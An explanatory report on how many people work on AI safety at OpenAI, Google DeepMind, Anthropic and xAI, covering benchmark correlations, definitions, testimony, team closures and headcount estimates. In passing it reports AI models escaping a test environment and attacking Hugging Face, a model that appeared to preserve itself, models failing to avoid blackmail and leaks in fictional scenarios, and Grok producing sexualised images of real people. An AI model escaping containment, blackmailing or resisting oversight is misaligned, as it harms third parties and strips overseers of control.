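They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical exam questions. After putting the tests on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. For model *i*, the capabilities score is

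capabilities score of *i* = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

where B is the table of scaled scores and PC₁ is the list of weights. This one number captured about 71% of the variation among the models. They then calculated the rank correlation between it and each safety benchmark. A correlation close to 100% means that ordering the models by ability gives almost the same list as ordering them by safety. They treated anything below 40% as low. Some of their results are below, scored so that higher always means safer.

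| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| BBQ Ambiguous | Avoiding stereotypes when facts are missing | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
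| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a companion post, says that around half of the benchmarks have a high correlation. The MT-Bench result is directly relevant to RLHF because it suggests that a developer can raise its score for "alignment with human preferences" just by building a more capable model. Ren and colleagues also criticised Google DeepMind for reporting one part of the BBQ bias test as a measure of safety. That part has a correlation of 76.8%, and the test's creators had included it only as a comparison.

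Ren and colleagues would define AI safety as research goals whose progress can be measured separately from general progress in capabilities. Applied to staff, this would divide them differently from all three definitions. It would cast doubt on scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise systems that outperform their supervisors, because scores on two datasets its researchers commonly use have correlations of 77.7% and 88.8% with general capabilities. Yet a sub-team at Google DeepMind works on this problem, including on debate, and its work is about as central to the narrow definition as any. The objection is stronger against the datasets than against the researchers, who may be making progress on supervision even if these tests can't distinguish it from general accuracy.

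The two scores could also rise together without either causing the other, because a developer's newest model tends to be both its most capable and the one with the most safety training. The companion post warns that the figures may change as models improve, and says that TruthfulQA tracked ability less closely among weaker models. A reader of the post objected that the paper relies on the "slope" of the relationship without explaining it in its methods, and argued that once the correlation is known, the slope only adds how much the scores vary between models. That seems right, but the objection is about presentation and doesn't affect the correlations.

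Later studies support the worry, but they don't show that safety is the same thing as capability. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of the same property, though for privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation with capability was strongly negative. Accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. But tests of refusal and excessive refusal did measure something distinct.

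In a smaller study, *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that models with higher combined scores for general knowledge tended to complete more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The study covered only about 20 models, so the sizes of these correlations are uncertain. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, concludes that capability and safety improve only partly together. It also concludes that training aimed specifically at safety reduced agents' vulnerability by much more than greater capability alone would predict, which is a good reason to employ people to work on it.

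"Safety washing" can also mean that companies employ safety researchers for show, to discourage regulation or attract talent. Shah rejected this accusation in 2025, at least for DeepMind, whose founders were interested in AGI safety in 2010, when being associated with the subject hurt people's prospects. This is decent evidence about why the founders cared, but we can't infer much from it about why Google pays for the team now.

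### Four hard cases

An engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests belongs in the middle and broad counts. The work protects models in use, but companies also have commercial reasons to do it, so it falls outside the narrow count unless the engineer works on a team devoted to severe risk. The same engineer may train refusals for both nerve agents and crude jokes. Part of the job is also to stop the model from refusing too much, which annoys customers. Desai and colleagues found that models with higher scores for refusing harmful requests tended to do worse at avoiding excessive refusals. Yu and colleagues stress that a higher refusal rate doesn't prove there is less harm in the world, and Google describes refusal training in its own advert as a surface-level method that isn't enough for agents.

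A security engineer who guards model weights counts only under the broad definition. Yet the job may matter more for severe risk than many in the narrow group, because theft of the weights could undo the work of the refusal engineer and the filter builders. The reason to leave it out of the smaller counts is that a developer would protect its most valuable property even if it had no interest in safety. Delaney and colleagues also exclude protection against theft from their definition of safe AI development, though they call it potentially valuable. A broad count should still include only the security staff who protect the weights, since most companies also employ security staff to look after laptops and payrolls.

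An interpretability researcher who spends a month debugging a product stays in the narrow group in a headcount, because the team's aim hasn't changed. In full-time equivalents, that month should be counted elsewhere, depending on the bug. Finding out why Gemini has been helping people write malware is product safety, which fits the middle definition, while finding out why it has been getting dates wrong in spreadsheets is capabilities work. Often nobody can know in advance which kind of work it will be, as with the model that appeared to be preserving itself but turned out to have had ambiguous instructions.

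Someone who reviews abusive accounts does trust and safety enforcement, which falls under the broad definition. The Shallow Review website, an outside directory of AI safety work, lists banning accounts alongside refusal training under "Mitigations" in its entry for Google DeepMind, which would put the reviewer in the middle group. That grouping makes some sense when the reviewer is tracing a hacking campaign and passing what they learn to the people who build the filters. Most account review is probably more routine, covering spam, fraud and harassment as well as dangerous uses. If the reviewer works for an outside contractor, a headcount of the developer's own employees will leave them out under every definition.

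## What is known about staff at each company

Somebody in a position to know has publicly given a total for safety staff at only one of the four companies, OpenAI. For Google DeepMind, a range from 2024 covers part of the safety work. For xAI, a press report describes one very small team. No number has turned up from Anthropic or its researchers.

### OpenAI

In May 2026, Zico Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to The Verge's live updates (Lopatto and Field, 2026). Kolter is a Carnegie Mellon professor who sits on the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation and chairs the company's safety and security committee. He was a witness in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Musk, who owns xAI, argued that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich insiders, so the jury heard a good deal about how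 the company treats safety.

Kolter also went through the groups that do this work. They fit the three definitions roughly as follows.

| Group | Its work, as reported from the testimony | Smallest definition that includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Helping to train models in line with human values | Narrow, probably |
| Safety systems | Guardrails and evaluations | Middle |
| Preparedness | OpenAI's framework for catastrophic risks | Middle |
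| Model policy | The model spec, which sets out how models should behave | Middle |
| Other teams | Investigations | Broad, if they investigate users |

The 200 is therefore closest to a middle count. The list doesn't include the engineers who protect model weights or the people who deal with governments, and a broad count would include both. A narrow count would be much smaller, because only the alignment team looks like the kind of research group it would include. Even that team may not qualify, since training a model to respect human values is also part of making a product people want. Lopatto and Field don't break the total down by team, so the narrow count can't be worked out from it.

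Kolter's sworn testimony as chair of the safety committee is better evidence than an outsider's guess from staff profiles. But he doesn't manage these people and presumably got the number from OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in a large one at a trial about whether it had given up on its mission. It is also unclear whether the number includes contractors or how people who split their time were counted. "About 200" would still have been a fair answer if the payroll showed 170 or 230.

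Kolter also testified that his committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". A headcount doesn't measure that kind of authority, and a small safety staff with the power to delay a release may do more good than a large one without it.

### The AGI safety staff in 2024

A much smaller number for OpenAI comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned in April 2024. He told Fortune that August that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported this as a loss of nearly half the staff concerned with the long-term risks of very powerful AI.

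Goldman names ten people who had left, so most of the drop of 14 is easy to check. The ten include Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist; John Schulman, a co-founder; and Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with Sutskever. The starting figure of 30 depends on Kokotajlo's memory, and the figure of 16 depends on what he could learn after four months outside the company, though he still had friends there doing this work. OpenAI responded with a statement about its safety record that, as Goldman quotes it, gave no other number.

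Kokotajlo described people at OpenAI giving up one by one as the company shifted its focus to products, and he didn't think their departures were coordinated. He believed OpenAI was fairly close to building AGI but wasn't ready for it. He could not speak for everyone who had left, and a few may have gone for better offers.

Kokotajlo's 16 and Kolter's 200 count different groups and could both have been right at the same time, so they don't show that OpenAI's safety staff grew twelvefold in under two years. Kokotajlo counted people who worked on keeping a future AGI under control. Goldman notes that other staff worked on the safety of existing models, and Kolter's total includes that kind of work.

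A better comparison for the 16 is McAleese's estimate of 15 technical staff in 2025, which suggests that the small group had not recovered a year later. This evidence is weak because McAleese was counting from outside, partly by looking at publications. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. If he was right, an outsider who counts researchers by their papers will undercount them.

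### The teams OpenAI closed

OpenAI has closed three teams whose names suggest they worked on safety. The Superalignment team sought ways to control AI systems far more capable than people, and OpenAI dissolved it after Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The company closed the AGI Readiness team later in 2024 and the seven-person Mission Alignment team in February 2026.

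Rosie Campbell worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, and Musk's lawyers called her as a witness at the same trial. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported her testimony that the team studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. The team was particularly worried about a few companies controlling a disproportionate amount of AI capability. She said OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it was dissolving the team. According to the site, she learned at the same time that OpenAI would also dissolve Superalignment, but Goldman had already described that team as dissolved in August, so one of the dates is probably wrong.

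The closures don't show how many jobs were lost. OpenAI let members of Superalignment and AGI Readiness look for other posts in the company and reassigned the Mission Alignment staff. Kokotajlo said in 2024 that some of the remaining Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. Kolter testified in 2026 that other teams were doing some of the research that Superalignment and AGI Readiness used to do.

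Neither man is reported as saying how much "some" was or which projects had stopped. Campbell left because she saw no opening to do the work she wanted, which suggests that part of the readiness work did stop. She told the court that OpenAI would find it difficult to achieve its mission "without that kind of work being done".

Campbell also testified that OpenAI shifted its focus from research toward commercial products while she worked there. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* quotes her describing the company she joined in 2021 as "very research-focused". Her testimony helps Musk's case and Kolter's helps OpenAI's, but both could be true, because OpenAI's safety staff could have grown while its work on long-term risk shrank. A company with more products and users needs more people to build guardrails and investigate misuse, and the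 200 include those people.

The closures also affect different counts. Closing Superalignment would lower a narrow count, at least until its former members joined another research team. AGI Readiness was at least partly a governance team, since it was interested in who controls AI, and to that extent closing it would lower only a broad count. Some people's jobs no longer fit any obvious category. Josh Achiam joined OpenAI in 2017 to do safety research and testified that he is now its chief futurist, thinking about the effects of AI on society, the economy and international security. It is unclear whether he is one of the 200.

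### Reorganisations since the testimony

Kolter's list of teams soon went out of date. In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems for two years, was leaving OpenAI after a restructuring. Wired first reported the new arrangement, which Stan (2026) described in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose job now covered both research and safety, and Saachi Jain would run safety systems until the company found a permanent head. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

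The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed the report and added OpenAI's denial a day later. A spokesperson said the team still existed, with research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain. Nobody disputes that senior staff inside existing teams are now responsible for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

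The disagreement is largely about what counts as a team. The headcount hasn't changed, but someone counting named teams may find one fewer. Constantin was concerned that no single team now had the whole picture. The timing made this look worse, because a few weeks earlier OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others.

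OpenAI's reply addresses part of the concern, since one executive still oversees all of the subjects, but it doesn't specify how many people work on them or for how much of the week. An expert on biological risk who moves into a larger team with the same assignment may have less time for it because of that team's deadlines, and a headcount wouldn't show this. But the expert may also find it easier to get a safeguard built when working alongside the engineers who would build it. Without figures from before and after July, preferably in full-time equivalents, outsiders can't tell which effect is larger.

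### Google DeepMind

In an August 2024 update on their work, Google DeepMind's AGI safety staff wrote that they had grown by 39% the year before and by 37% so far that year. A reader asked how big the AGI alignment and frontier safety teams were, and one of the staff who wrote the update replied that anything between 30 and 50 people was defensible, depending on where you drew the boundaries. This range left out people who worked on present-day safety or on adversarial robustness, which means keeping a model reliable when someone deliberately tries to make it fail.

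That is an insider's figure for roughly the narrow definition, though frontier safety also includes testing for dangerous capabilities, which belongs in the middle one. Even someone who knew everyone involved couldn't get closer than 30 to 50, because the uncertainty was about whom to include, which payroll records wouldn't have settled.

The growth rates allow a rough check. Growth of 39% and then 37% multiplies a team by

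1.39 × 1.37 ≈ 1.90

so 30 to 50 people in August 2024 implies about 16 to 26 at the start of 2023. McAleese had estimated 20 for September 2022, which fits well. His estimate of 30 for 2025 fits less well. It is at the very bottom of a range that was already a year old, for teams that had been growing by more than a third annually. The reader who told him the true number was above 40 was probably right.

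Nobody at Google seems to have given a newer figure. If the teams had kept growing at 39% a year, they would have had between 60 and 100 people by the summer of 2026, but there is no evidence that they did. According to the July 2026 statement, frontier safety is now spread across many Google teams, so much of the growth may have happened elsewhere in the company.

Shah and Farquhar describe some of these other teams' work. The AGI Safety and Alignment Team assesses risks with many partner teams, and the assessment of Gemini 3 Pro drew on partner teams' research into whether models can manipulate people or carry out cyberattacks. Google's security staff helped build the systems that monitor AI agents inside the company. The AGI Safety and Alignment Team also contributes to safeguards, "though less centrally", so others must do most of that work.

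The count of 30 to 50 includes these partners only if they belonged to the two teams, and many of them probably spend only part of their time on severe risks. A middle count for Google DeepMind must therefore be larger than the narrow one, perhaps several times larger, but no source supports a particular number. Shah and Farquhar's team also advised on more than 70 pieces of outside research in two years, much of it presumably by students and independent researchers, whom a count of Google's employees would leave out.

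The team works on many problems for its likely size. Besides the interpretability, oversight and Deep Alignment work, its members study whether people can follow a model's written reasoning, design tests that tempt a model to sabotage its task, and do mathematical work on how to infer an agent's beliefs and goals from its behaviour. If the team had 50 people, each of its seven research areas would have about seven. The number of people in each area is a better guide to whether enough people are working on a problem than the company's total.

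### Anthropic

Anthropic has presented itself as the most safety-conscious of the large developers. The best outside figure for its safety staff is still McAleese's estimate of 40 technical staff in 2025. He used the same method that probably gave too low a number for Google DeepMind.

Anthropic describes teams such as Alignment, Interpretability and the Frontier Red Team on its research page but doesn't give their sizes. Even the Alignment team does more than pure research. According to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, the team develops methods and data for training Claude and tests whether Claude stays honest, but it also works on the assistant's "ideal persona", which is part of what customers pay for.

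Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm*, reported in July that Anthropic was looking for analysts to stop its models from helping anyone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. These safeguards jobs fall under the middle definition and are easy for outsiders to overlook. However, job adverts don't show how many people a company hired.

Anthropic's description of itself as "an AI safety and research company" further complicates the count, because almost any employee could qualify as safety staff. The company's theory is that a careful developer at the front of the field makes the whole industry safer, and a spokesperson told Fortune that it wants to create "a race to the top on safety". On that theory, an engineer who makes Claude faster contributes to safety by helping to keep Anthropic at the front. Even if the theory is right, a headcount based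 on it would be useless for comparing companies, because the engineer's counterpart at xAI does the same job.

Anthropic's broad description of itself was nearly accurate at first. Nolan (2026) writes in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough, and that it had a safety team before a product. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. This fits the State of AI Report's finding that long-term alignment researchers made up 42% of the staff in 2021.

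The share must have fallen a long way since. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) takes its staff total for the end of September from the company's registration filing. To keep 42% of those 5,300 employees on alignment, Anthropic would need more than 2,200 alignment researchers, about six times the number of safety staff Olson found at all four companies together. Her count also gives a rougher upper limit for the spring. Even if all 373 of her safety staff had worked at Anthropic, they would have made up only 19% to 25% of the company, depending on the estimate of its size. So unless Olson missed a great many people, the share had fallen to 25% or less by then, and the true figure was surely much lower.

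Anthropic was tiny in 2021 and almost certainly has several times as many alignment researchers today, but they are now a minority in a company they once nearly dominated. Nolan spoke to three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, and reports that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown. Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, resigned in September 2026 over safety concerns and spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day the company went public. Five sources can't represent more than 5,000 people, and one resignation barely changes the headcount. But culture matters when interpreting any headcount, because a safety team of a given size probably gets more done when colleagues outside it share its concerns.

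Anthropic clearly has detailed data about its own workforce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) uses the company as a case study of how AI changes work. Its key findings cover the share of junior technical jobs the company advertises, sales per salesperson and the number of contracts staff process, but not the size of the safety teams. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, writes in the foreword to its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) that Anthropic owes the public "an honest accounting of our work" and will publish such a report every year. A headcount by team, using the same definitions each year, would be a useful part of that accounting and take the company very little work to produce.

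### xAI

In February 2026, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported in the Washington Post article *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* that xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, citing two sources. The Independent and other outlets soon repeated the figure, but the claim still depends on the Post's two sources. Musk and xAI didn't respond to the Post's detailed request for comment.

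People often leave out three details of the original report. It describes 2025, so it was already somewhat old when people began citing it alongside Olson's count in March 2026. It covers only xAI's "AI safety team", which worked to prevent major harms such as users building cyberweapons, not everyone at the company whose work touched on safety. And the Post compared the team with "dozens of staffers on similar teams at OpenAI or other rivals".

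The Post's comparison is much fairer than Mentat's, which sets two or three people at xAI against roughly 200 at OpenAI. The 200 covers at least five kinds of team, including the people who write the rules for the models' behaviour. If "dozens" means at least 24, a rival had at least 8 to 12 times as many people as xAI in the Post's comparison, against 67 to 100 times in Mentat's. xAI had far fewer people in both, but the larger ratio is mostly a result of counting different jobs.

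Other staff at xAI might also count. Siddiqui and colleagues mention a small group of senior leaders who oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour. The company also had hundreds of "AI tutors", who label Grok's answers so that engineers can improve the model. Some of that labelling probably served safety, but the Post also reports that the company dropped its advice to skip sexual material, and that some staff trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations. A middle count could reasonably include tutors who label dangerous requests so that Grok learns to refuse them, but not those who were teaching it to produce explicit material.

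X, the social network that Musk also owns, had its own safety teams. Their members repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities, and had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. A broad count that included these teams would make xAI look better staffed, but they were poorly placed to change how Grok behaved. In January 2026, after xAI had built its image editor into X, Grok produced a wave of sexualised pictures of real people. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that about 23,000 of the images appeared to show children.

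The people in charge of safety have mostly changed since then. Three of the senior leaders in the Post's report announced in early December 2025 that they were leaving. Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) reported that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who had led research and safety, announced his own departure the following February. Musk attributed some of that winter's departures to a reorganisation to work faster. Former employees gave The Verge another explanation, which The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* summarises. One said that many people had grown disillusioned with Grok's sexual content and lack of safety standards, and another that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". The second claim, taken literally, conflicts with the Post's report of a small safety team, but it is more plausible as a judgement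 about how little influence that team had.

After the scandal over the images, xAI also tried to recruit more people to the AI safety team. It advertised jobs including an engineer to build models that detect abuse, spam and threats to child safety, and a manager to handle requests from law enforcement. xAI also advertised for a manager for a team that labels data on safety risks and policy compliance. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, has since bought xAI, and SpaceXSI's *Member of Technical Staff* advert is for a product safety engineer to work on Grok's image tools.

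Nearly all of these jobs are in product safety or trust and safety. If xAI filled them, its middle and broad counts have risen since 2025, possibly by a large percentage because they started so low. Nothing in the adverts suggests a research group like those at Google DeepMind or Anthropic, so the narrow count may still be close to zero. The size of xAI's team hardly affects Olson's total, because the difference between three people and ten is too small to change an estimate of "a few hundred".

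### Developers outside the four

Much less is known about the safety staff of the other large developers. McAleese's company estimates include Meta, with 5 technical staff in 2025, but not Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese company. A company's absence from the estimates is weak evidence that it has no safety team, particularly for the Chinese developers, since a reader had complained that his list left out many Chinese groups working on AI safety.

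The figure for Meta is probably too low under all but the narrow definition. Meta has employed people to work on "responsible AI", which usually covers fairness and privacy as well as safety. David Evan Harris, a Berkeley academic whom the Post quotes on Grok, did this work there until 2023. McAleese would have left out most of these people because he counted only dedicated technical teams.

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon present the same problem as Google because each employs people to deal with fraud and abuse across all of its businesses. Microsoft and Amazon also sell access to other companies' models, so some of their safety staff may be working on the safety of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models as well as their own. A staff total for any of these companies would mean little unless we knew which products it covered.

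## How the total changes with the definition

Someone with a full staff list from each of the four companies could work out the number of safety staff under any definition. For a definition *D*, the calculation is

safety FTEs under *D* = Σ (h × s)

where h is the number of people on a team, s is the share of their time that *D* counts as safety work, and Σ means adding up the results for every team at every company. Dividing the sum by total staff gives the percentage. A headcount uses the same list but treats s as 1 for anyone who does some work that counts.

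Suppose a company with 4,000 employees has 100 engineers who spend 20% of their time testing a model for dangerous behaviour, equivalent to 20 FTEs. It also has 40 alignment researchers, 80 people who build misuse safeguards and 150 who review abusive accounts, all full-time. The narrow definition counts only the alignment researchers, who are 1% of staff. The middle definition adds the safeguards team and the engineers, for a total of 140 FTEs or 220 people (3.5% or 5.5%). The broad definition also includes the account reviewers, for a total of 290 FTEs or 370 people (7.3% or 9.3%). The company could truthfully say that 1% or 9% of its staff work on safety, depending on the definition and on whether it counts FTEs or people.

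### The figures for each company

None of the four companies publishes the list of teams that the formula needs. The table below includes only sourced figures, each placed under the definition it fits best. Most of the narrow figures are McAleese's estimates from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*.

| Company | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 (McAleese, 2025) | about 200 (Kolter, May 2026) | unknown |
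| Google DeepMind | 30 (McAleese, 2025); 30 to 50 (a staff member, August 2024) | unknown | unknown |
| Anthropic | 40 (McAleese, 2025) | unknown | unknown |
| xAI | unknown | 2 or 3, one team only (Washington Post, on 2025) | unknown |
| All four | 85, without xAI | unknown | unknown |

Seven of the twelve company cells are unknown, including the whole broad column. The placing of the others is approximate.

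McAleese's rows can't be split because he gave each organisation a single category. All 40 people at Anthropic are under "Interpretability", although the company also has an alignment team. His governance estimates, 10 people each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, don't fit any column. Adding them to the technical rows gives 25 at OpenAI and 105 at the three companies, but those sums include part of the broad group and leave out most of the middle one.

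The table sets a rough floor for the middle total. Everyone in a narrow count is also in a middle count, so the four companies should have at least 200 + 30 + 40 + 2 = 272 people under the middle definition, if none of the teams has shrunk. The real number could be much higher. OpenAI's 200 would be 4.4% of about 4,500 employees. If Google DeepMind and Anthropic had the same proportion, they would have had nearly 400 such staff between them in spring 2026, and the middle total would be close to 600.

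Olson's 373 falls between those two figures and very probably includes a good deal of product safety work. If it were a narrow count, McAleese would have missed more than three quarters of the people he was looking for, at companies whose safety researchers are fairly well known in the field. Even the Google DeepMind employee who answered a question about team size went no higher than 50. A narrow count of 85 would be 0.8% of the 11,000 employees.

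### How much of the gap is due to definition

Olson counted about 3.6 times as many people as McAleese, even when McAleese's total includes governance staff. Olson's looser definition may not explain the whole difference, because her count is also about six months newer and may have used a different method.

Those six months matter because the companies are growing fast. *Anthropic*, an organisation chart published by The Information, put Anthropic's staff at more than 2,000 in November 2025 (Pasricha, 2025). An update put it at around 3,000 the following May (Palazzolo, 2026), an increase of about half in six months. If the safety teams at all three companies had grown at the same rate after McAleese's count, his total of 105 would have reached about 160 by the time of Olson's.

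His method probably also made the company rows too low. The one row that an insider corrected, for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, should have been 18 instead of 10. Raising the 105 by the same proportion and then adding the growth gives

105 × 1.8 × 1.5 ≈ 284

On these assumptions, date and method together would account for two thirds of the gap, and the definition for the remaining 90 or so people. The assumptions are generous, since they use one academic centre to correct the figures for three companies, and Anthropic was probably growing faster than the other two. But even so, the definition could account for only a third of the gap, or for most of it.

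At OpenAI the definition must matter more. After the same two corrections, McAleese's 25 technical and governance staff would become about 70, and the 15 technical staff alone would become about 40, both far short of Kolter's 200. The groups on Kolter's list that McAleese wasn't trying to count could easily account for much of the gap. Without them, it would take an implausible hiring spree or a very bad estimate to explain it.

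### The companies' total staff

The percentage also depends on the total, and the totals vary a lot in quality.

| Company | Latest total found | Date | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 4,500 | March 2026 | unnamed people with direct knowledge, through the Financial Times |
| Google DeepMind | around 5,600 | March 2025 | The Information's organisation chart |
| Anthropic | about 5,300 | 30 September 2026 | the company's registration filing |
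| xAI | unknown | – | – |

OpenAI's figure is almost certainly out of date, because the company reportedly plans to reach about 8,000 employees by the end of the year (Fortune, 2026). No later report appears to confirm whether it is on track. Google DeepMind's figure is even older, at more than a year and a half.

xAI's total is hard even to define. SpaceX bought the company on 2 February 2026, as Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) records, six weeks before Olson's column appeared. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) describes a single AI unit at SpaceX that contains both X and xAI. A staff total for that unit would include people who run a social network, and their presence would make xAI's safety team look like an even smaller share of the company than it is.

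Anthropic's figure is the best because it comes from a registration filing, and companies have strong legal reasons to be careful about what they tell investors in one. The filing also provides a check on earlier outside estimates. *How many employees does Anthropic have?* (2026), by Revelio Labs, a firm that sells workforce data, estimated 4,747 employees for June 2026. Palazzolo's figure for a month earlier was around 3,000. Anthropic is very unlikely to have hired 1,700 people in a month, so most of the difference must come from how the two sources count or from one of them being out of date.

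EconoTimes reports that the filing also gave a total of roughly 940 for the end of 2024. Steady growth from there to 5,300 would have put Anthropic at about 3,700 in mid-May and 4,100 at the end of June. That makes the journalist's figure look too low and the data firm's too high, although growth may not have been steady. Revelio Labs also gives 617 employees for 2023, about twice the 300 that The Information reported for December of that year.

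If outsiders' estimates of a famous company's total workforce can differ by more than half, their estimates of its safety staff will be no more reliable. People roughly agree on what an employee is, and employees are easier to identify than people who do safety work, which their job titles may not mention.

With the same steady growth, Anthropic would have had about 3,100 employees when Olson's count appeared in March. Olson had put the company at roughly 2,000 in February, so if she used that number again, her total was about 1,000 too low. With 3,100 for Anthropic, the three companies whose size is known had about 13,200 employees, and 373 would be 2.8% of them.

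### Changing the total

The published 3.4% is 373 safety staff divided by 11,000 total employees. One could reasonably exclude accountants and salespeople and divide by research staff alone. If the four companies had 3,000 researchers between them, a number invented for this example, the share would be 12.4%.

That calculation is flawed because 373 probably includes people who aren't researchers. Someone who handles abuse reports, for example, would be counted in the numerator but not the denominator. Counting only safety researchers, with the narrow figure of 85, lowers the share of research staff to 2.8%. So the total that seemed more favourable gives a lower percentage than Olson's once both numbers cover the same kind of job. Combining this section's figures without matching their definitions could give anything from 0.8% to 12.4%.

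If OpenAI kept 200 safety staff while expanding from 4,500 to 8,000 employees, their share would fall from 4.4% to 2.5%. It would need about 155 more safety staff to stay at 4.4%. The latest available headcounts for the four companies total 15,400 without xAI, or 18,900 if OpenAI has reached its target of 8,000. The 373 people would now be 2.0% to 2.4% of the workforce. The companies have presumably hired more safety staff since March, but keeping the same share of the larger total would have required about 270 hires in nine months.

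By McAleese's estimates, Anthropic's technical safety staff nearly tripled, from 15 in September 2022 to 40 in 2025, while their share of the company fell by almost nine tenths. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reported that Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023 and 300 by late that year. Using the staff totals closest in date to McAleese's estimates, 85 and 2,000, the safety share fell from about 18% to 2%. McAleese was unsure of the 2022 number and thought it could be as low as 5, but even that would make the earlier share 6%.

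A fall like this is more worrying if the new employees are making the models more capable, because there would be more new systems to study and less time to study each. One reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that the number of capabilities researchers was growing by 30 to 40% a year, compared with McAleese's estimate of 21% for technical safety. At those rates, the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers would shrink by 7 to 14% a year. The decline may well be slower, because McAleese's growth rate is probably too low. The comparison also covers the whole field, not just the four companies.

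Revenue is another possible yardstick for product safety, since misuse should rise with use. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reported revenue of $6.6 million per Anthropic employee. According to EconoTimes, the figure was $1.4 million a year earlier. If safety staff had kept the same share of Anthropic's workforce, revenue per safety employee would also have grown nearly fivefold. Revenue is an imperfect measure of use because prices change, and automated monitoring lets one person oversee far more activity than before. Even so, each person's workload could grow while safety staff's share of the workforce stays the same.

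### Errors that lower or raise a count

The largest source of undercounting is probably safety staff who are spread across teams, at least at Google, where many teams now share the work on severe risks. Other people may be left out because their job titles don't describe their work, such as a "member of technical staff" who spends every day on refusal training.

Olson's count of 373 safety workers and the total of 11,000 both exclude contractors. If the four companies paid outside firms for 300 account reviewers, adding them to both figures would raise the share from 3.4% to 6.0%, because 300 people are a much larger addition to 373 than to 11,000. Contractors who label data to make a model more useful would add only to the total, which would lower the share. There are likely to be many of them, so including all contractors could give a lower share than including none.

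Other errors push a count up. A company can relabel a role without changing the work, for example by renaming a content moderation team "safety" or putting ordinary researchers under a manager whose title includes the word. This needn't be dishonest. For instance, OpenAI put research and safety under one executive in July 2026, and a count of everyone under that executive would mostly measure the size of the research department.

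A headcount also overstates the work when it counts part-time contributors the same as full-time ones. If a safety staff of 200 consisted of the 100 engineers from the earlier example and 100 full-time workers, the engineers would be half the headcount but do only a sixth of the work (20 of 120 FTEs). Kolter's figure could overstate the work in a similar way.

These errors don't reliably cancel out. An outsider's narrow count is more likely to be too low, a company's own figure is more likely to be too high, and Olson's count could be wrong in either direction.

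### How a stricter method shrank another count

The choice of method can greatly change an estimate, as a study of the much larger US AI workforce shows. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research institute at Georgetown University, used to estimate the number of AI workers from their occupations alone, a method that now gives nearly 28 million. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026) counted only people who help build AI systems and arrived at about 519,000. For the same country and time, the old method gives 54 times as many workers as the new one.

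The old method included whole occupations if they seemed relevant to AI. For the new one, Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita looked at what each job involved. Experts read 1,023 job adverts and asked whether each role directly contributes to the technical development of AI systems and whether it requires technical AI skills. They included a job if it clearly contributed, even if it didn't require those skills. If the contribution was doubtful, they included the job only when it clearly required the skills. A project manager on a team that trains models would count, but an expert who teaches clients about AI would not.

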